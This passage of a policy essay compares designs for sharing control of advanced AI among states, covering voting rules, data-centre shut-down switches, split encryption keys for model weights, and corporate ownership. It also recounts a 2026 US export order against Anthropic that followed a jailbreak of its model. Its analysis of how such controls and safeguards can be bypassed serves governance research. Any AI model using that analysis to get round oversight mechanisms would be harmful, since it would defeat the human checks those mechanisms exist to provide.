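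The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, a major chip producer, could join later but not as a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out at first would make China more likely to take part. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

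MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from a monopoly, which would give the developers time to slow down at dangerous moments, and from shared control, which would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

### Would a coalition of democracies resist a dictator?

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member fears losing power to the others, so it will insist on checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

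The older joint firms offer some support for the claim about fear. For example, Germany refused to let a French president's candidate run EADS alone. But governments that want protection do not always get it. In 1964 the European states had no rockets of their own and accepted an American majority in Intelsat.

A government's fear of its partners also gives it little reason to protect its partners' citizens. If an American president used the project's AI against domestic opponents but kept every promise to the allies, the allies might decide that it was none of their business, as the central banks did when the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower domestic dictators as well as protect the country from foreign ones.

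The voting rule determines whether the median leader matters. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, suppose that each democratic leader independently has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders had to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the risk would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Under MacAskill's voting rules, the same assumptions lead to two very different results. The United States can take ordinary decisions alone, so the risk there stays at 20%, however decent the median leader is. For major decisions, a would-be dictator in Washington would need the agreement of at least five of the eight other founders. The chance that the United States and at least five of the others have such leaders at the same time is about 0.2%. (Multiplying 20% by itself six times gives only 0.006%, but that is the risk for one particular group of six countries,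 and here any five of the eight partners will do.)

Independence is again the weakest assumption. If the founders share one fate 30% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, the risk on major decisions rises from 0.2% to about 6%. That is still less than a third of the risk with one country in charge. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar, argued that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. The member states might therefore come to behave like a single electorate, so that one failure could affect them all.

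A leader with no authoritarian impulses may also give in to pressure. The eight partners are all close to the United States, and several depend on it for their defence. The Dutch government had a clear legal right to stop URENCO's exports to Brazil in 1978, but it gave way to West Germany.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend the choice of democracies with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. This supports their choice, but 31% is still a sizable minority. Democracy also came under threat recently in South Korea, one of the proposed founders, when its president declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament overturned the declaration within hours, and he later lost his office. The 20% model leaves out such domestic resistance, so in that respect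 it may exaggerate the danger.

However, another reader replied that existing forms of government have never faced officials who could gain so much power so quickly. A parliament that can stop soldiers might not have time to stop a president who controls the world's most capable AI.

### How the votes would add up

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train the most advanced models without permission and do not attack members. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

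Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as it could in the early Intelsat. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any major decision, because the other shareholders together hold only 48% of the votes.

It is less clear how much the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just above the required two-thirds. If one average founder, with 1.9%, refused, the United States would need support from other shareholders. But companies would get no votes for their shares. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of shares would carry votes, and the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone.

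| Who votes besides the nine founders | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing, and later investors (if all are countries) | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 48 |
| Later investors only (if all are countries) | 57.8% | 8 of the other 38 |
| Countries in good standing only | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody | 77.6% | None |

The draft treaty fits the lower rows of the table better. It bases votes on equity but gives companies none, and it does not count their shares as abstentions. It also gives members influence over decisions in addition to the benefits that non-members in good standing receive. This suggests that the 10% would carry no votes either, except where its owners joined the project.

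The United States would probably start with two thirds of the votes, even if countries eventually bought the entire 23%. Those shares go on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably cannot vote.

The count of founders would then be the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty leaves it out. The treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty itself, so an American government could rewrite the whole agreement alone. MacAskill clearly did not intend this, since he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. But if governments adopted the text as it stands, the allies would have less protection than in 1964, when the United States always needed some of their votes on important matters. Governments could fix this by writing the founder count into the treaty or by capping the American vote,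 as Intelsat did in 1973.

Under the founder count, the Five Eyes countries would need only one of the four chip countries to reach six. The chip countries could block a major decision only if all four refused. In Tsebelis's terms, some of the English-speaking partners may be close to "absorbed", because they would seldom object to anything the United States and one chip country both wanted.

The list of major decisions is also shorter than Intelsat's. It covers the choice of company, the release of models and their weights, and the enforcement of the rules. It does not mention the budget, which needed allied votes in Intelsat's early years. It also leaves out the appointment of the project's head, so the United States could install a loyalist by an ordinary vote. The rule on releasing models might not cover their use inside the project, and an incumbent who wanted secret help from a powerful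 model would not need to release it.

The founders would set constraints on how the AI behaves, which could limit even a government that controlled the data centres. MacAskill suggests that these constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If they worked, the AI would refuse to help a president seize power. But the partners would have to be able to check how the company had trained it, and the company would probably be American, with most of its staff within reach of American prosecutors.

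The treaty is meant to be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A similar promise helped the allies in Intelsat's case because the American lead was expected to shrink. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought also left open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

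### Data centres and shut-down switches

MacAskill proposes three physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that only six founders together could unlock them. The draft treaty includes only the division of computing power.

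If the United States seized the data centres on its soil, it would lose access to the half abroad, which would slow the training of new models. But running a copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it did, so the American half would be enough to run the models the project had already built.

The United States might also have some power over the foreign half. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) questions how much control a state gains by hosting a data centre, because the centre can also fall under the laws of the country where its operator has its headquarters and the country where its users live. If American cloud companies ran the project's foreign sites, Washington could try to give those companies orders.

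The shut-down switches would let the partners act inside the host state without sending anyone there, which partners in most of the earlier cases could not do. A partner who used them during training could stop the United States from finishing a model. Once American officials had copied a finished model to other computers, the switches could not shut down those copies. American engineers might also disconnect the switches before anyone could use them.

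According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), systems for disabling chips remotely concentrate power in the few states that produce the chips, above all the United States. The government that these systems are supposed to restrain would therefore have the most influence over how they work.

The switches could also give a single founder great power to obstruct the project. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use them alone, but giving every founder "access" suggests so. New Zealand, for example, might own less than 2% of the project and still be able to stop it. Its leader could threaten to do so to extract money or favours, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine governments. If each leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the nine does. Most leaders would gain little from shutting down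 a project that benefits their own country, but they might win concessions just by threatening to.

A better design might use chips that shut down automatically unless six founders renew their permission every week. The United States could not get around this by cutting a cable, and no single founder could abuse it. But four founders together could halt the project, and the United States might find that just as hard to accept.

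MacAskill doubts that the United States would agree to the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would remove most opportunities for blackmail. But the other founders could not destroy the American chips, so it would do little to stop an American government that already had the weights.

### Splitting the key to the model weights

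Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run the model. MacAskill suggests protecting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing. The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two founders should be able to recover it. The project draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 on a graph and rises by 3 with each step to the right. It tells the first founder that the line reaches 10 after one step, the second that it reaches 13 after two, and so on. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A single founder learns nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through that founder's point.

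To require six founders, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, so that even five founders together learn nothing about the key.

This is safer than cutting the weights themselves into nine pieces. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) explored that approach and noted that its security depends on how hard the missing pieces are to reconstruct. A founder with part of a model might be able to retrain the rest.

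Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine founders, so no founder could do it alone, and blocking it takes four refusals. Six of the other eight founders could therefore unlock the weights without the United States, even though it can veto any vote. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar problem with international votes on the rules for AI chips, where a coalition could force a leading state to share its technology. States might accept that risk if they did not know which of them would be in the lead, but the United States has a fairly good idea that it would be.

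The main weakness is that a data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy the weights. If six founders agreed to run a model in Virginia and American officials copied it, the founders could not then take back their consent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a similar point about locked models in general. Shared keys can delay or prevent a release, but they do not stop misuse by insiders after training.

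In theory, the weights could stay encrypted while the model runs. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a working example with three sites, all of which had to help decrypt each result. The answers matched an ordinary calculation's to within two trillionths, but the model was a small statistical one, the kind used to study patients' survival. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled out such methods for training large neural networks because they needed too much computing power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed them as an unsolved problem for shared control of AI models.

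A more practical option is to use chips that decrypt the weights only in a sealed area that the data centre's staff cannot read. However, the partners would have to trust the chips' designer, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. A president willing to seize a data centre might also order the designer to help open the seal.

Secret sharing would therefore protect the project best against an ordinary thief or a government that wanted to use a model still in storage. It would give much less protection against the host of a data centre where the model was already running.

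### Speed, leaks and the loss of competition

MacAskill says an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and so might fall behind its competitors or make serious mistakes. To address this, he proposes giving the partners influence over only a few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as letting the United States "call the shots day to day".

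The number of founders would probably do little to slow even major decisions. If each of the eight partners independently objects to 20% of sound decisions, as in the earlier example, they would block only about 6% of those that the United States supports. If all eight had to agree, they would block 83%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate draft treaty, comes closer to that stricter rule by letting any member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. A project that had to choose when to train and release its models could hardly work under such a veto.

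Leaks are a more serious concern, because more governments and staff would have access to the project's secrets. The Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing intelligence, and a thief would have to steal from six founders to get the divided key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company. But any foreign data centre that ran a model might hold a complete copy of its weights. The foreign sites are supposed to limit American control, yet each one gives another host government, or an insider like A. Q. Khan, a chance to steal the weights. The partners could reduce this risk by using some of those sites only for parts of the training.

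The monopoly may be the hardest part of the plan to defend. Today an incumbent who wanted to control the most advanced AI in the United States would have to deal with several competing companies. The treaty would combine their work in one organisation, where the incumbent's government would hold a majority of votes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become very powerful compared with any single signatory. MacAskill lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations.

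MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a private company could be even worse, because its chief executive might outwit the board and become a dictator. They also expect the government to intervene if a company gets close to AGI, and think it is better to prepare a multilateral project than to end up with a hasty national one. This is a good argument if intervention is inevitable. Otherwise, several companies may be harder to capture than one, although the same government can pressure them all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed leaving AI to private companies and spreading their shares among investors around the world.

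### Why would the United States join?

According to MacAskill, the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. This outside leverage is stronger than any Europe had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment that chipmakers currently cannot replace. But the leverage would weaken once the United States had enough chips or its own supply chain.

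MacAskill argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. This small concession makes the plan easier to accept, but it also limits how well the plan would protect the partners. The shut-down switches would restrain an American president far more than the voting rules would, but MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse them.

He also thinks the project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve extremely fast. They would then gain more from sharing the risk, and the allies might make more drastic threats. But American leaders would also gain more from keeping the technology for themselves. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not suggest much interest in giving foreign leaders the power to shut the technology down.

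China is another difficulty. Rendall and colleagues compare plans for an international AI monopoly to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it. MacAskill would invite China to join and buy shares, but not as a founder. The Chinese government might reasonably see a project in which the United States holds most of the votes as an American one, and speed up its own AI work.

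### Neutral sites and a "CERN for AI"

Other designs rely mainly on the choice of location or members to prevent domination by one state. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They want it in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

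A small host would be less able than the United States to defy the other members. But if the whole project were in one place, anyone who seized that place would control all of it, and a powerful neighbour might find Singapore easier to intimidate than the United States. The proposal also has no voting rule, so it does not settle who could give orders to the director. Hausenloy and colleagues would let most countries join but restrict access to the most advanced research. This would reduce leaks but leave many members unable to check what the others were doing.

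Calls for a "CERN for AI" refer to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote in the governing council. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recalls that twelve countries founded CERN under a binding treaty after their experience of unchecked nationalism, and argues that the Commission's AI plans fall far short of CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, offers a more detailed European design, with one site for researchers and between one and five for computing. If there were several computing sites in different countries, no single host would have all the machines.

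*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together without the United States or China. Leaving out the superpowers avoids an American majority, but it does not restrain an American government that controls better models of its own, unless the joint project can catch up.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of such a project that would do most for safety, such as a merger of all the companies combined with a pause, are probably unrealistic. It argues instead for a treaty with inspections. Inspectors could report that a government had broken the rules, but they would have no key or switch to stop it. A European laboratory would have its own keys and switches, but it would still need American-designed chips, which the United States could refuse to sell.

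## AI companies today: one host government, foreign state investors and a European joint laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both are headquartered in San Francisco, and no treaty gives another government a vote in either company. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models worldwide for nearly three weeks, although it held no shares in the company and had no seat on its board.

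### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities.

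On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

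The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that in its tests, many weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

There were some signs of a political motive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court over an earlier blacklisting, celebrated the order. But the warning had come from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests.

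The order therefore isn't a clear case of capture, but a president who only wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter. The department used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department didn't need a vote in Congress, a hearing or public notice to send it.

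The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export, because the user gets answers but not the model weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

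The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign developers use a model's answers to train their own models (distillation). Rozenshtein thought the legal theory at least plausible. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Even an unlawful order can be effective for weeks, because a company that defies it before a judge rules risks heavy penalties.

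The American subpoenas to SWIFT relied on host-state law too, but SWIFT could respond by moving European data out of the United States. Anthropic would have to move its leaders, staff and computers as well, and American export controls could restrict the transfer of its technology.

### What the government gained afterwards

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

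When it announced the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to provide technical staff and computing power for the tests, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

The government influenced OpenAI without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. Its managers had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Both companies objected to case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic wanted a process set out in law, and OpenAI said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

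In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest AI models. A White House official said that it did not approve releases. ChinaTechNews reproduced the report in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In early August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but kept the text secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

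The secrecy also affects other governments. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, an ally could not test an American model for hidden loyalties or dangerous abilities, even if the company wanted the ally's help. Any system of shared supervision would first need the host state's permission to examine the models.

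Some power to stop a release is easy to justify. Days before the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order had no published standards and required no outside assessment, so it depended heavily on the good faith of the officials who sent it.

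### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. The buyers got very little control. Only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

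Anthropic's October filing set out two main sources of control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. The trust may be a weaker check than its power to elect directors suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left.

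This structure is a strong defence against a government that tries to gain control by buying shares. Even if a government bought every share on the market, it would have at most 49.9% of the general votes and could not choose most of the directors. The structure protects much less against a host government, which can threaten the founders with prosecution or send the company another letter. A host government would also have only seven people to intimidate, fewer than the shareholders of a widely owned company, although those seven may be more committed to resisting.

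A government could also pressure Anthropic's suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Two of its suppliers, Google and Broadcom, bought about $10 billion and $1 billion of its shares in November. Both are American companies that need the US government's goodwill for other reasons, so Washington could put pressure on Anthropic through them.

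### Foreign state funds as shareholders

Several foreign states already own parts of frontier AI firms through their investment funds. GIC (2026), which invests Singapore's reserves, announced in May that it had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round. Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, were among the other significant investors. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI.

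The May announcement mentions no board seats, vetoes or other special rights for the funds. Since Anthropic's listing, the founders' special share has also limited every other shareholder's voting power. If all the other shares had equal votes, a fund that owned 4% of the company would have about 2% of the votes on general matters but would receive 4% of any dividends.

The June order showed how little these investments protected the investors' countries. Weeks after the two Singaporean funds invested in Anthropic, the US government forbade the company to serve Singaporeans. Iran had a similar experience with Eurodif, although it had a contract for part of the output, while the Singaporean funds had bought their shares as an investment.

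A foreign fund would also find it hard to buy real control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review foreign purchases that would give the buyer control of an American company or access to its sensitive technology, and the president can block them. This protects American companies from capture by a foreign government, but it also means other states can gain strong influence over an American AI company only if the US government agrees.

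The funds have some influence even without a vote, because AI companies need enormous sums and the funds might invest in the next round. Gulf states can also offer sites for data centres. But Anthropic can now also raise money on the stock market, which makes any single fund less important. The funds' governments also might not use their influence to protect the public, since Abu Dhabi and Qatar are monarchies without competitive national elections.

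### Should the US government own shares?

The US government might also become a shareholder. President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders has made his own proposal, and OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% stake in July, without reaching an agreement. How much control a 5% stake would give the government depends on the rights attached to it.

Two American precedents from 2025 show how much the powers attached to a government stake can vary. In August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government's "golden share" in US Steel earns no dividends, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving production abroad. US Steel later dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration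 threatened to use this veto.

| What the US government has | Share of the profits | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Intel | About 10% | Votes with the board on most matters, no board seat |
| Golden share in US Steel | None | Veto over a list of decisions, and one director |
| Corporate income tax | 21% of taxable profits | None |
| Export controls on AI models | None | Can stop a company from serving foreigners |

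If the purpose is to share the profits of AI with the public, a 5% stake would add fairly little to the tax the government already collects. Out of every $100 of taxable profit, $21 goes to the federal government, and 5% of the remaining $79 is just under $4. The stake could still be valuable if the company's share price rose a great deal, because the government could sell it. The government would not need voting rights for that, and Congress could require it to hold only non-voting shares.

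Ordinary voting shares would not give the government control of OpenAI either. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, so an ordinary 5% shareholder could not choose any of them. A golden share with a veto over new models or changes of leadership would be much more dangerous, because the veto would pass to each new president, including one who wanted to use it against political opponents. US Steel's charter gives the golden share's veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to two government departments afterwards.

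Even shares without votes create a conflict of interest, because the official who decides whether a company can release a model would also help run one of its owners. The government might approve a risky product to raise the value of its shares, or treat a competitor more harshly. Owning shares also gives the government a reason not to harm the company, but a 5% stake is unlikely to deter a president who wants something badly. If the government gave an order that cost the company $10 billion, it would lose only $500 million on its shares.

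None of these versions would create shared control among states. Other governments would need rights that the United States could not cancel alone. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would at least give the other founders a formal part in major decisions, even with an American majority of 52%.

### Spreading the shares around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) sets out Nick Bostrom's plan to leave AGI to private companies with shareholders around the world. This is a less direct way to involve other countries. The companies would remain subject to their host government's rules. Other countries could gain from AGI through their pension funds, state funds and private investors, and so would have less reason to race against the leading companies or sabotage them.

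Wide shareholding is also meant to deter the host government from seizing a company. A president who seized a company with only a few rich owners might face lawsuits and bad publicity. If millions of people held the shares, many voters would see their savings shrink, and foreign governments would complain on behalf of their own investors. Other American companies might also find it harder to raise money, because investors would fear further seizures. The plan needs no new treaty, since stock exchanges and property laws already exist.

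But if more of the shares were sold abroad, the president would face more anger from foreigners over a seizure and less from American voters. Suppose that a seizure would destroy $1 trillion of shareholders' wealth. If Americans owned half of the shares instead of 90%, their losses would fall from $900 billion to $500 billion, while foreigners' losses would rise from $100 billion to $500 billion. Wide ownership within the United States might therefore deter a seizure more than wide ownership elsewhere, although foreign owners are more useful for persuading other countries not to race.

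The harder problem is that a government can control a company without taking anyone's shares. After the June order, Anthropic's investors still owned the same shares, but the company could not offer its best products. A government could also demand secret use of a model or the dismissal of certain staff. The share price might hardly move if the demand stayed secret, or might even rise if the company got large government contracts in return. Investors who care mainly about money would then have little reason to object.

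International law might help some foreign investors, because certain investment treaties let them claim compensation from independent arbitrators if a state expropriates them. However, the state can usually argue that it acted for security reasons, and even a successful claim brings money years later and would not recover a stolen AI model.

Bostrom's plan would probably work best against a government tempted by a company's profits, since the lost investment and goodwill could outweigh the gain. It offers much less protection against an incumbent who expects AI to bring lasting political power. Part of the plan is already in place, because Anthropic's listing lets investors in many countries buy its shares. But those investors can't dismiss directors, so they can do little except sell if they think the company has given in to a government.

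### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint AI laboratory in Paris. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission. EFAI is the closest thing to a multi-state AI project that governments have agreed to so far, but it is much smaller than the American AI companies.

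The laboratory will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion of initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years and that governments will contribute computing time. Eight large European companies also promised in Paris to work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, but it is unclear whether their pledge is part of this funding.

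Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI from a French press report, puts the computing time at 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. The initial funding is about a hundredth of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales in November. EFAI therefore plans to look for new kinds of AI, such as models of how the physical world behaves, which might succeed with less computing power than its competitors have.

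The founders want EFAI to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. They did not set it up to resist their own governments, so its rules may do little to prevent capture. The announcements describe it as a non-profit venture between governments and private partners, but that description leaves open its precise legal form, where it will have its seat, and how the seven states, the Commission and the private backers will vote.

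The voting rule could greatly affect how well the laboratory works. If each of the seven governments independently objected to 20% of sound decisions, as in the earlier invented examples, a unanimity rule would block 79% of them, while a rule requiring five of the seven votes would block 15%. The founders could still require unanimity for moving the laboratory or giving one state exclusive use of its work. They could also give some votes to independent directors, as at STMicroelectronics.

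Cooperation between states may already have delayed EFAI. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a non-profit called the European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* also lists models of the physical world among the research priorities. If this initiative was the forerunner of EFAI, as seems likely, EFAI launched at least eight months late. Bringing in five more countries may have caused some of the delay, but the search for private money could also have contributed.

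Openness could protect EFAI in a different way than secrecy protects URENCO. If the laboratory publishes its models, a government that seizes its offices will get little that it could not have downloaded. The partners would still have to protect the staff, computers and any unpublished work. Publication would also let every other government use the results, including governments the founders would never accept as partners, so it would suit early research better than a finished AGI.

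If the computing time comes from public machines in several countries, one host country could withdraw its own machines but not take over the rest. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, the machines EFAI already had would keep running, but the laboratory could fall further behind with each new generation of chips.
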